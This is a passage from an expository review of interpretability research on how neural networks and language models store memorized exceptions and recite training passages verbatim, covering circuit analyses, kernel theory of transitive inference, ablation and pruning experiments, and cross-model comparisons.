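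Damaging the rule's path should have different effects depending on whether the network stores exceptions in a separate path or as small changes to the rule's path. If they are in a separate path, the network should still return them when it can no longer apply the rule. If they are changes to the rule's path, they should fail along with the rule. Finding the rule's answer inside the network isn't enough to tell which mechanism it uses, because that answer could also form before a separate path overrides it.

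### Two tasks with wrong answers

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked for the mechanism in small transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the model's answer.

One model learned to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Of its 40,000 training sums, 2,000 (5%) had a random answer in which every digit was wrong. Another model learned facts about invented people, such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It also learned to answer questions that combine two facts, like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Of its 6,400 training questions, 320 had a wrong answer. By the end of training, both models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers they had trained on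 and were nearly perfect on new problems.

The analysis covers only the first token of each answer, which for a sum is the thousands digit. This digit largely determines the rest of the answer. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a sum the model had memorized wrongly, the model completed the true sum almost perfectly.

Early in training, the addition model gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabeled problems. It began switching to the wrong labels only after about 5,000 of its 12,000 training steps. Image classifiers also learn the rule before the exceptions, but Liu and Lu found the opposite order in modular addition with full-batch training. A copy of the addition model saved at step 1,000 still applies the rule to problems on which the final model gives a memorized answer, so researchers can compare the same neurons on the same problem before and after memorization.

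### Does the rule's answer still form?

Du and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what the addition model had computed partway through. They took the running total after each layer and converted it into an answer as if that layer were the last. After the next-to-last layer, the first digit of the answer was the true one for about 50% of the mislabeled problems and the memorized one for about 10%. After the last layer, it was the true one for about 0% and the memorized one for about 100%.

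The model therefore still computes at least part of the rule's answer for problems it has memorized. Adding only the two thousands digits, without any carry, would also give the right first digit about half the time, so the sum may have been incomplete when the memorized answer replaced it.

For the questions about people, the researchers trained a probe on the output of each layer. At layer 5 of 8, it found the true answer for just over 30% of the mislabeled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. They tested the probe on only 64 questions because they had used the other 256 to train it. The addition result also held in a larger model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained from scratch on the same sums.

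These results are evidence against the idea that the network skips the rule whenever it recognizes a memorized problem, but they don't show whether the memorized answer depends on computing the rule.

### Damaging the rule's path

Du and colleagues searched each model for two circuits, one for new problems and one for memorized wrong answers. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and neuron blocks that reproduces nearly all of a behavior. For each connection, they estimated how much the answer's score would change if the connection carried the signal from a randomly chosen other problem, and they kept the connections with the largest effects.

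They judged the result by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $s$ is the average score of the expected answer. The intact model gives $s_{\text{clean}}$, a run with signals from another problem gives $s_{\text{corrupt}}$, and a run with only some signals replaced gives $s_{\text{patched}}$. If these scores are 10, 2 and 8, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

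At 99% faithfulness, the memorization circuit overlapped substantially with the circuit for new problems and often contained all of it. In the addition model, though, the memorization circuit included such a large share of all the connections that it would contain most of any other circuit too. The overlap there is therefore weak evidence that the exceptions build on the rule.

Removing one of the rule's intermediate results is a better test. To answer a new question about the crush of Adam's mentor, the model has to work out that the mentor is Drew. It doesn't need this step for a memorized wrong answer, which it could attach to the whole question. The researchers found the directions in a layer's output from which a probe could identify Drew, and removed them until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. This hurt performance on new questions most, but it also made memorized answers much less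 likely, especially at layer 2.

The memorized answers therefore depend on an intermediate result of the rule, such as "the mentor is Drew." But the network may use that result only to help identify the question, which it has to do to return a stored answer. A separate path could use the result this way without using the rule's final answer.

Tests on the addition model's attention heads fit this reading. Some heads in the first layer read the thousands digits, and others read the hundreds digits. Disabling the thousands-digit heads badly hurt the model's answers to new sums and had a smaller effect on memorized ones. Disabling the hundreds-digit heads hurt the memorized answers about as much as disabling the thousands-digit heads did, but barely affected the first digit of new sums. The first digit of a sum depends mainly on the thousands digits, whereas any digit can help identify a particular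 problem.

Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads each memory over many inputs and intermediate results instead of using a lookup table. But they assume a strict table, which fails if any part of the key is missing. A table that returned the closest match would get worse gradually, as the model did, so the result rules out only a strict table.

### One neuron and one wrong sum

The clearest evidence for small changes to the rule's own path comes from single neurons. While the final addition model processes a mislabeled problem, Du and colleagues replace one neuron's output with its output from step 1,000 and measure how much the faithfulness of the wrong answer drops. Repeating this for every neuron shows which ones the memorized answer depends on most.

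One training problem was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the true sum is 7564. To see what the most influential neuron does in general, the researchers mapped its output on 200,000 random problems outside the training set. At step 1,000, it was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum falls in the second range, and the neuron's output on this problem was 2.07.

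In the final model, the map still had the same broad pattern, but the neuron's output on this problem had dropped to 0.18. The neuron no longer responded to a sum in the 7,000s for this one pair of numbers. The researchers say this suppression lets the model answer 6108.

Earlier work found that language models do arithmetic with many rough heuristics, which individual neurons carry out by responding to certain kinds of problem. In an outlier heuristic, a neuron keeps its general pattern, but its response to a particular memorized input shifts. This fits Liu and Lu's finding that filtering frequencies within neurons recovers the rule better than selecting whole neurons.

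A neuron chosen for its large effect might be unusual, so Du and colleagues also replaced the outputs of whole neuron blocks, one layer at a time. Putting back the outputs from step 1,000 sharply reduced the faithfulness of memorized answers but only slightly affected that of new sums. Accuracy on new sums, already nearly perfect in the final model, returned to 100%. In the lower layers, even using outputs from a random other problem did little harm, so the memorized answers depended mostly on neurons in the higher layers.

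This experiment shows that the exceptions depend on what those neurons learned after step 1,000, but not how the neurons changed. If the network had stored the wrong answers in idle neurons, restoring those neurons' earlier outputs would erase the exceptions just as well. The evidence that working neurons shifted slightly therefore comes from the activation maps, which the researchers show for only a handful of problems. It would help to know how many of the influential neurons were already contributing to ordinary sums at step 1,000.

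### An ordered list with one pair reversed

If an exception changes the path that computes the rule, it may also distort the answers to similar inputs. The activation maps of the addition neurons became noisier after memorization, though this hardly affected the answers to new sums. Such distortions are easier to find in an ordered list, where it is clear which items are near the exception.

Psychologists test transitive inference by teaching a person or animal that A beats B, B beats C and so on, then presenting new pairs such as A and C. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, added an exception to this task. In a five-item version, the learner trains on A > B, B > C, C > D and D > E, but also on D > B, so B, C and D form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors. A successful learner memorizes the loop and still concludes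 that A beats E.

Cheng and Lippl solved this task for kernel regression. As in the kernel example with 100 labels, a prediction has a part that comes from what inputs share and a part specific to one training example. Each item $j$ has a rank $r_j$, and each trained pair has its own correction $t_{jk}$. The prediction is

$$f(j,k)=r_j-r_k+t_{jk},$$

and a positive value means that $j$ beats $k$. New pairs have no correction, so the ranks alone decide them. Ranks can't form a loop, so the learner needs corrections to store one.

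The balance between ranks and corrections depends on how the kernel compares pairs. Let $\kappa_s$ be the similarity of two identical pairs, $\kappa_o$ that of two pairs with one item in the same position, and $\kappa_d$ that of two pairs with no such overlap. Then

$$\alpha=1-2\,\frac{\kappa_o-\kappa_d}{\kappa_s-\kappa_d}$$

measures how far the kernel treats each pair as a separate case. With similarities of 1, 0.4 and 0, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Without regularization, the learner matches every label exactly and has the lowest possible value of

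$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sum_j r_j^2+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j,k} t_{jk}^2,$$

where the second sum counts each trained pair once. A small $\alpha$ makes corrections expensive, and a large one makes ranks expensive.

### Working out the ranks

The five-item list is symmetric, so C has rank 0. Let A have rank $x$ and B rank $y$. Then D has rank $-y$ and E has rank $-x$. Every trained pair must give a prediction of 1, which fixes the corrections:

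- A > B and D > E each need $1-x+y$.
- B > C and C > D each need $1-y$.
- D > B needs $1+2y$.

With $\alpha=0.2$, the quantity to minimize is

$$5(x^2+y^2)+5\left[2(1-x+y)^2+2(1-y)^2+(1+2y)^2\right].$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives $3x=2+2y$ and $9y=2x-2$, so $x=14/23$ and $y=-2/23$. The same calculation without the exception gives the other ranks in the table.

| Item | Rank without the exception | Rank with D > B |
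|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.36 | 0.09 |
| E | −0.91 | −0.61 |

The learner correctly ranks A above E, but the difference in their ranks has shrunk from 1.82 to 1.22. Inside the loop, the order has reversed, so D is now above C and C is above B. This order agrees with the exception, D > B, but contradicts the ordinary pairs B > C and C > D. Those two pairs each need a correction of 1.09, while the exception needs only 0.83.

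If all the corrections were deleted, the network would therefore still answer D > B but would get B > C and C > D wrong. In the example with 100 labels, removing the exception's own term restored the rule's answer. Here it would not, because the exception has also changed the part that carries the rule.

The reversal comes from the items at the ends of the list. If the loop stood alone, its three ranks would all be zero. But A has to beat B, and training favors small ranks, so it gives A a moderate rank and pushes B slightly below zero. For the same reason, it lifts D slightly above zero.

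### Which kernels succeed

At $\alpha=0$, the learner has only ranks, so it generalizes but can't store the loop. At $\alpha=1$, it is a lookup table and can't order new pairs. For any value in between, a learner without regularization memorizes every training pair and correctly orders items on the same side of the loop. Comparisons across the loop are less reliable, because the exception lowers the ranks of the items before it and raises the ranks of the items after it.

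The five-item list is too short for this to cause an error. In a list of nine items in which item 6 beats item 4, the same equations put item 3 below item 7 once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3. Cheng and Lippl found that adding ordinary items makes such errors much more likely, while lengthening the loop has a weaker effect. A very wide layer of random ReLU neurons has an $\alpha$ of about 0.15, which is low enough for it to order the nine items correctly.

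Regularization makes the errors more likely because it shrinks the corrections, which gives the ranks more influence on the trained pairs. With enough regularization, the learner still returns the exception but gets the ordinary pairs inside the loop wrong. It can also reverse pairs on opposite sides of the loop. Regularization often improved predictions in the Rules-and-Facts model, but the new inputs there came from the same distribution as the training data, whereas the ordered list tests pairs that are farther apart than most of the trained ones.

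### The same errors in language models

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5. The models learned nine-item lists of sports teams or poker hands, with item 6 above item 4, and answered questions such as whether one team would beat another. The researchers used 100 random lists for each kind of team and 50 for each kind of poker ordering.

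The models mostly ordered items on the same side of the loop correctly. On pairs that spanned the loop, their accuracy varied widely and sometimes fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were making systematic errors. They also did worse on the ordinary pairs 4 > 5 and 5 > 6 than on the exception 6 > 4, and only the ordinary pairs fell below 50%. As in the kernel, memorizing the exception hurt performance on the neighboring pairs more than on the exception itself.

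When training changed only the output weights, stronger regularization eventually made the models place item 7 above item 3. This is not very surprising, because training only the output weights is close to kernel regression. The errors after full fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on the two smaller models, are more informative because all the weights could change. The results from a third method, LoRA, which trains a compact set of added weights, fitted the theory less well. Using fewer added weights often improved accuracy inside the loop, whereas stronger regularization lowered it.

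These tests measured only answers, so it is unknown whether the language models contain anything like the kernel's ranks. The exception was one of only nine trained comparisons. In the addition task, each wrong answer was one of 40,000 problems, and the errors were random, so they didn't push the rule in any one direction. These differences may explain why a single reversed pair did visible damage while 2,000 wrong sums did almost none.

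Treating the answers across the loop as errors also assumes that the exception is local. Poker gives this assumption some support. Starting hands can form loops in which each hand is more likely to win against the next, but Cheng and Lippl found that pairs outside these loops usually still followed the transitive order.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, so finding one circuit for ordinary inputs and another for exceptions doesn't prove that the network handles them separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to answer D. The task was the same throughout, but some sequences used rare words and others common ones.

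Researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. In the largest model, two circuits found using words of different frequencies shared on average 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits found using different samples of equally common words shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search for circuits rather than from word frequency.

The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. Connections that the search selected for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as they did on that range. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that a network can contain several interchangeable routes to the same answer, and small differences between inputs can determine which route the search selects.

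To check that their method could detect a real separation, they trained small transformers on a task where each prompt began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it had to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both. In six, switching off the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, and switching off the neuron blocks there had the opposite effect. Circuits found for one task gave no consistent benefit on the other.

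A transformer can therefore develop a separate path for memorized answers. But in this task the cue indicated which path to use, and a mislabeled sum has no such cue. The network has to recognize the individual problem instead, and the outlier heuristics suggest it may do so with neurons that also carry out the rule.

The extra connections that Du and colleagues found in their memorization circuits may store exceptions, or they may be alternative routes that the search happened to keep. One test would be to add them to the circuit for new problems. If they store exceptions, they should bring back the memorized wrong answers without improving accuracy on new problems. The connections that both circuits share need checking too, because the same component can carry different signals for different inputs.

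## Does verbatim recitation by language models use dedicated components?

The small transformers that learned separate paths for copying and recall had a cue in every prompt indicating which path to use. The opening words of a memorized passage could give a language model a similar cue to recite the rest, so recitation is a natural place to look for components that mainly handle memorized material. Some researchers have traced recitation to a single attention head or a tiny set of weights, while others have found that it uses much of the model.

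### What counts as recitation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in greedy decoding it outputs the most probable one. Researchers usually test verbatim memorization by giving the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checking whether the next 32 tokens it produces match the passage exactly. They call a passage that passes this test 32-extractable.

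Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, instead measured a passage's memorization length, which is the largest number of tokens the model got right before its first mistake, across several prompts. They prompted the model with stretches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from the passage and had it write 64 more each time. They left out prompts that already contained the start of the continuation, since the model could have copied it.

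A recited passage resembles an exception because knowing a language isn't enough to predict an author's exact words. Unlike a wrong label on an image, it rarely contradicts the rule. A model would predict many of its tokens without having memorized the passage, such as a closing bracket or the last word of a set phrase. Models have also usually seen the passage many times. Huang and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. In their sample of passages memorized by the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole training set.

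They read the other 6% and found that the model had probably not memorized these from a single exposure. About half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were variants of more common text, continued a pattern such as a numbered list, or combined frequent phrases. A version of the model saved before it trained on a passage could often produce that passage or something close to it. Extractability can therefore overstate memorization as measured by the memorization score, which counts only what the model couldn't produce without training on the example.

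Huang and colleagues supported this with a direct test, in which they inserted a new passage into a single training batch and continued training for 200 steps. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited at most about 12 tokens of the passage, and only about 5 if its words had been shuffled. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

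### A model and its twin

For their main experiments, Huang and colleagues continued training two copies of a saved version of Pythia. They used the same text for both, except that they replaced some examples in one copy's text with new passages, each repeated at regular intervals. The other copy was a control that showed how the model would have behaved without these passages.

Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages newer than Pythia's training text, and made a shuffled version of each. Larger models and models that had trained longer before the experiment memorized longer stretches. With one exception, models also memorized ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization makes use of general language ability. If a model instead stored each passage under a unique identifier, shuffled text should be easy to memorize,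 because its odd word combinations make it distinctive. Ordinary text may also be easier to memorize because the model can already predict more of it, which leaves less to store.

They then analyzed 2,000 tokens that a 160-million-parameter model had recited from 120 passages, some of them shuffled. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. The other 75% must depend on something the first model learned from the passages.

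### Which words trigger a passage?

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of the prompt affect recitation. They replaced the model's internal state at one layer and one prompt token with the state from a random text, then checked whether the next recited token changed.

As the recitation went on, fewer tokens depended on the prompt. Many depended instead on nearby grammar. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object on its verb. In passages without clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially its rarer tokens.

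Most of the dependence ran through the middle layers, which suggests that the model responds to the prompt's meaning as well as its exact words. The 6.9-billion-parameter model still continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly when the prompt changed the Dursleys' address from number four to number ten, or called them "the Dursley family", but not when it changed their name to Kingsley.

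Huang and colleagues suggest that the model stores information about some of a passage's tokens and fills the gaps by ordinary prediction. But later tokens may also depend less on the prompt because each recited token becomes part of the input for the next one. A model could store every word of a passage so that every few words lead to the next, and it would still need the original prompt less and less. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers replaced states only at the prompt's tokens. They also replaced one state at a time, which misses cases where the model can use any of several tokens interchangeably.

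### Exchanging components between the twins

Huang and colleagues next copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model. Copying the states of the last layer made the control produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were compatible. With states copied from any single layer, the control could produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row.

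They also asked whether each component of the control model could do the work of its counterpart. Take the block of neurons in one layer. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ be the success rate when the control receives the output of the memorizing model's block, and $p_{\text{in}}$ the rate when it receives only that block's input and computes the output with its own weights. Let $p_{\text{none}}$ be the rate when it receives neither, though it still gets the rest of the layer's signal. The score is

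$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

If these rates are 70%, 50% and 20%, for example, $R$ is 30/50, or 0.6. The control's block then produces 60% of the effect, even though it never trained on the passage.

Most attention and neuron blocks scored above 0.5. The neuron blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4 scored lowest, at around 0.3. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorized information, but that this information would still be hard to isolate.

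This is good evidence against a separate module for recitation, but weaker evidence against dedicated weights. The control can't recite the passages, so the stored information must be in the differences between the two models' weights. The scores suggest that these differences are spread over many components that otherwise do the same work in both models. Each component could still contain a few weights that matter only for recitation, and swapping whole blocks wouldn't reveal them.

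In another experiment, Huang and colleagues allowed training to change only some of the weights. With the attention heads frozen, the model could still memorize a passage that appeared once every 10,000 examples. It recited 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model with no frozen weights. When passages appeared only once every 50,000 examples, neither the model with frozen attention heads nor the one with frozen neuron blocks memorized any.

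The frozen attention heads had learned only from ordinary text, so a model can memorize a passage without new attention patterns if the passage appears often enough. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization requires changes to the neuron blocks. The comparison somewhat favors the neuron blocks, because they contain 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads contain 17%.

### An early head or the last layers?

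Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found more specific traces of memorization in a small model, GPT-Neo 125M. Memorized paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. One attention head in a low layer, which attended mostly to rare tokens, seemed especially involved. Changing a few distinctive tokens early in the prompt could often corrupt the whole continuation. They could also make the model unlearn paragraphs by changing only the weights with the largest gradients. Even so, they describe memorization as spread across several layers and components.

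In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) found that switching off attention in a model's highest layers reduced recitation while preserving performance.

These findings conflict only if both methods show where the text is stored. A large gradient means that small changes to a weight would strongly affect the recited text, and weights in early layers affect every layer after them. Switching off a late layer can stop a recitation that early weights started, just as removing the tripling from layer 3 erased the wrong label in the invented four-layer network. An early head could pick out the words that identify a passage, and late layers could turn the result into output.

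Huang and colleagues tested whether the unlearning had removed the paragraphs. They edited GPT-Neo 125M with Stoehr and colleagues' method, changing 0.1% of the weights, and tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage, either shortening or lengthening the original prompt or replacing a word with a similar one. On average, the edited model recited 23 of 50 tokens with the original prompt, 36 with the best shorter or longer prompt, and 34 with the best word replacement. For this method and a similar one that changes all the weights, altering the prompts raised the share of passages that the model could recite in full from 22% to 56%.

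Some of the altered prompts included up to 20 tokens of the continuation, and the researchers counted only the best result for each passage. Even with this help, a model that no longer stored a passage would be unlikely to recite it in full. The edits had probably blocked one way of retrieving many of the passages without removing them.

### Guessed and recalled passages

The early and late results might also come from different kinds of text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested this in *Guess or Recall?* using attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. For a 64-token passage, each attention head produces a 64 by 64 grid of weights. The researchers treated these grids as images and trained small convolutional networks to distinguish different kinds of passage.

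They compared 54 ways of dividing passages into kinds, assuming that a good division should be easy to recognize from the attention weights. An earlier scheme with four categories did poorly, with the networks scoring 64.7 out of 100 on the category they recognized worst. That scheme had separated memorized passages with many copies in the training text from those with few copies, and both of these from passages that follow a pattern.

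The best scheme scored 89.0 and had only three categories. One is for passages that the model doesn't recite. Recited passages count as "guessed" if the prompt largely determines the continuation, for instance because it repeats earlier text, and as "recalled" otherwise. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but this scheme still scored highest after a correction for chance.

Dentan and colleagues found that in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the attention weights that identified guessed passages were strongest around layer 6 and linked repeated stretches of text. Those that identified recalled passages were strongest in the last layer and linked each token to the few just before it. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages Stoehr and colleagues had studied were computer code, which is easy to guess because its syntax is strict. They conclude that Stoehr and colleagues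 had mainly found the mechanism for guessing, whereas switching off the late layers had disrupted recall.

This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The networks learn whatever features distinguish the categories, and those features may not produce the recitation. Guessed passages contain repetition by definition, so one would expect links between repeated stretches even if the model had never trained on the text. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't switch off any attention weights, ignored the neuron blocks, and studied only Pythia.

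The mix of recited passages varies a lot between models, which could make results differ. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, sampled the training text of 20 models from six families. Code, mathematics and similar structured text made up 74% of what Pythia-12B recited, and free-form prose only 9%, so an average over its recited passages mostly describes how it handles structured text. For OLMo2-32B, the figures were 40% and 48%, though these are rough because Chen and colleagues counted one mixed category of its training text as prose.

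### Where training writes a passage

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia models through training, mainly the one with 1 billion parameters. The researchers removed code and text with internal repetition from their sample, and the lower layers still stood out. This counts against the idea that these layers are involved only in guessing. The study covered 64 passages that the finished model recites. Half occur more than five times in the training text, and the researchers call reproducing these "recitation". The other half occur at most five times, and reproducing these is called "recollection". For comparison, the researchers used 64 passages that the model doesn't recite, again half repeated and half rare.

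At each saved version of the model, they calculated how one training step would change the loss on a passage $x$, and split this change by source. Part of the step comes from the passage itself, part from other training text, and part from weight decay. If $u$ is the part from one source, it changes the loss by

$$-\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(g,u),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. The first factor measures how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, the second how large the change is, and the cosine whether it helps or hurts.

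Training on a passage improved the model's prediction of that passage most when the finished model recites it. For most of training, the cosine between a passage's gradient and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated recited passages, about 0.25 for rare recited ones, and about 0.18 for passages that the model doesn't recite. These values were highest in the lower layers and in the neuron blocks. Recited passages were also most sensitive to changes in the lower layers.

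Other training text worked against the repeated passages, especially in layers 0 to 3, but had little effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting repeated passages, so the model has to see them repeatedly, whereas rare passages occupy weight directions that other text hardly disturbs. Near-copies could also explain the difference, because the researchers counted only exact copies, and variants of a "rare" passage elsewhere in the training text would help the model retain it.

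Memorization also started within the first 1% of training. The loss on repeated passages diverged from that of the comparison groups after 256 steps, and the loss on rare passages did so after 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, and its score on a grammar test first leveled off around the same time. The model's grammar and memorization therefore developed together, whereas image classifiers usually learn the rule well before the exceptions.

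Dentan and colleagues found no separate attention pattern for memorized passages with few copies, but Eichin and colleagues found that these passages have a different training history. Both findings can be right, because passages maintained differently during training may still produce similar attention when the model recites them.

The calculations are approximate because Pythia's saved versions don't include the optimizer's internal state. Eichin and colleagues left out the optimizer's momentum and estimated another part of its state. They note that this could bias the results, and that larger models or other architectures may behave differently.

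### Tiny cuts and exact matches

Eichin and colleagues also used ablation to test the locations they had identified. They ranked the weights of Pythia-1B by how much each had helped to lower the loss on the memorized passages, then set the top ones to zero. Excluding the weights that encode input tokens, zeroing about one weight in 50,000 was enough to stop all the recitations. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1.

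They then removed whole attention heads. Without one particular head in the first layer, the model could recite only 5 of the repeated passages and 1 of the rare ones, but its loss on the comparison passages also rose by about 0.25, which means its typical probability for the correct token fell by about 22%. They found such a head in models with up to 1 billion parameters but not in models with 1.4 billion or more.

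These are the most precise locations reported for recitation. They show that recitation can depend on very few weights, but not that those weights store the passages. A head that picks out rare words might be necessary for reciting any passage even if it stores none of them. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the early head belongs to a shared mechanism. They also tested the ablations on the same passages they had used to choose the weights. If removing those weights also erased other memorized passages, the weights would belong to a general mechanism for recitation; otherwise, they would be specific to the passages in the sample.

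Exact matching also makes recitation look more fragile than it is. Suppose damage to a model changes 5% of the tokens it outputs, independently of each other. The chance that a run of 32 tokens stays intact is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, so about four out of five recitations fail even though, on average, 95% of the tokens are still correct. Even with undamaged models, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

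*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* cut recitation by 44 to 94% by removing attention heads. The researchers looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at one of two language benchmarks, WikiText-103 or LAMBADA. To find them, they gave every head an on-off switch and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on. The table shows the results for prompts and continuations of 32 tokens.

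| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Recited before | Recited after | After removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| GPT-2-XL, LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
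| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

Removing random heads cut recitation about as much, but it severely damaged the models' language ability. GPT-2-XL's perplexity on WikiText, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.08 to 146.82. Removing the selected heads instead lowered perplexity to 9.16. The random-removal result for GPT-2-XL is 330 for both benchmarks, even though the number of removed heads differs, so one of these entries may be an error.

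The two benchmarks led to different sets of heads, and the researchers conclude that recitation is distributed across the attention heads. Removing random heads had a similar effect, which supports this conclusion better than the difference between the sets does, since the sets may overlap a lot. In GPT-2-XL, they must share at least 87 heads, because they contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads.

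It is less clear that the models kept their general ability, because the researchers measured each pruned model only on the benchmark they had used to select its heads. Heads that are unnecessary for encyclopedia articles may matter for code, which makes up much of what Pythia recites. However, some evidence suggests that the effect was selective. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the heads cut the lead of the model's top choice over the runner-up by 59% on memorized passages, but by only 7% on others. The researchers call their explanation correlational and note that a comparison with equally predictable text is still missing.

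### Comparing model families

Most of this evidence comes from Pythia and a few other older models. Chen and colleagues included newer ones, with up to 32 billion parameters. They added random noise to the internal states at the first layer and compared the attention heads' outputs with and without the noise. The difference generally shrank in later layers, but it shrank less for memorized passages. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that recitation relies on specific components.

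Sensitivity to noise is weak evidence for separate components, because recitation could use the same components as other text but require more precise input. Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized continuations harder to corrupt than others. This is compatible with the noise sensitivity Chen and colleagues found, because Stoehr and colleagues changed tokens in the prompt and looked at the model's output, while Chen and colleagues disturbed the internal states and compared attention.

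Chen and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each layer. The probability of the correct token rose sharply in the late layers for both memorized and other passages, though it rose higher for memorized ones. A late rise is therefore part of how these models produce any output. They suggest that early layers retrieve a passage and late layers turn it into words.

To look for heads shared across types of text, they replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. They then compared the most important 20% of heads between pairs of text types, such as code and legal documents. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which would be about 11% for random lists.

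| Model | Overlap between text types | Overlap between passages of one type | Heads important for every type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 15.0% | 67.6% | 0.00% |
| OLMo3-32B | 22.5% | 96.6% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder-7B | 13.6% | 96.8% | 0.00% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the small group of heads that matter for nearly all types of text, and think these heads may be responsible for memorization itself. But in several models this group is empty or nearly empty, and the overlap between the important heads for different types is often close to chance, so which heads matter seems to depend mainly on the type of text. Because the ranking used only memorized passages, the same heads might matter just as much for code or legal text the model has never seen.

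The published formula for a head's importance counts the tokens that stay the same when the head is removed, so a high score would mark an unimportant head. This may be a misprint. Whichever way the score works, removing one head from a large model may often change no tokens, which would leave many heads tied. If the ranking always broke ties in the same order, the overlap in important heads between passages of one type would look larger than it is.

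The distribution of important heads across layers was similar within model families but differed between them. Between Pythia models of different sizes, the similarity was close to 0.9 out of 1. The heads and layers that matter for recitation in Pythia are therefore a poor guide to which ones matter in an unrelated model.

### Memorizing gets faster with practice

Natural text makes it hard to separate memorization from language ability. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) therefore trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. The most common sequence appeared twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly.

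After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. They call this speedup meta-memorization. The old and new sequences share no content, so the model must have learned something reusable about how to memorize.

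The speedup resembles the start-up cost that could explain why image classifiers needed fewer presentations per random label in larger datasets. In Nguyen and colleagues' 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed to memorize the sequence of rank $k$ fell roughly as $k^{-0.7}$, so a sequence 100 times rarer needed about 1/25 as many presentations. If the models had memorized nothing during a fixed start-up period and then worked at full speed, the exponent would be close to −1, because the presentations wasted on each sequence would be proportional to its frequency. The measured exponent was farther from −1, even in one-layer models (about −0.85), which suggests that memorization improved more gradually.

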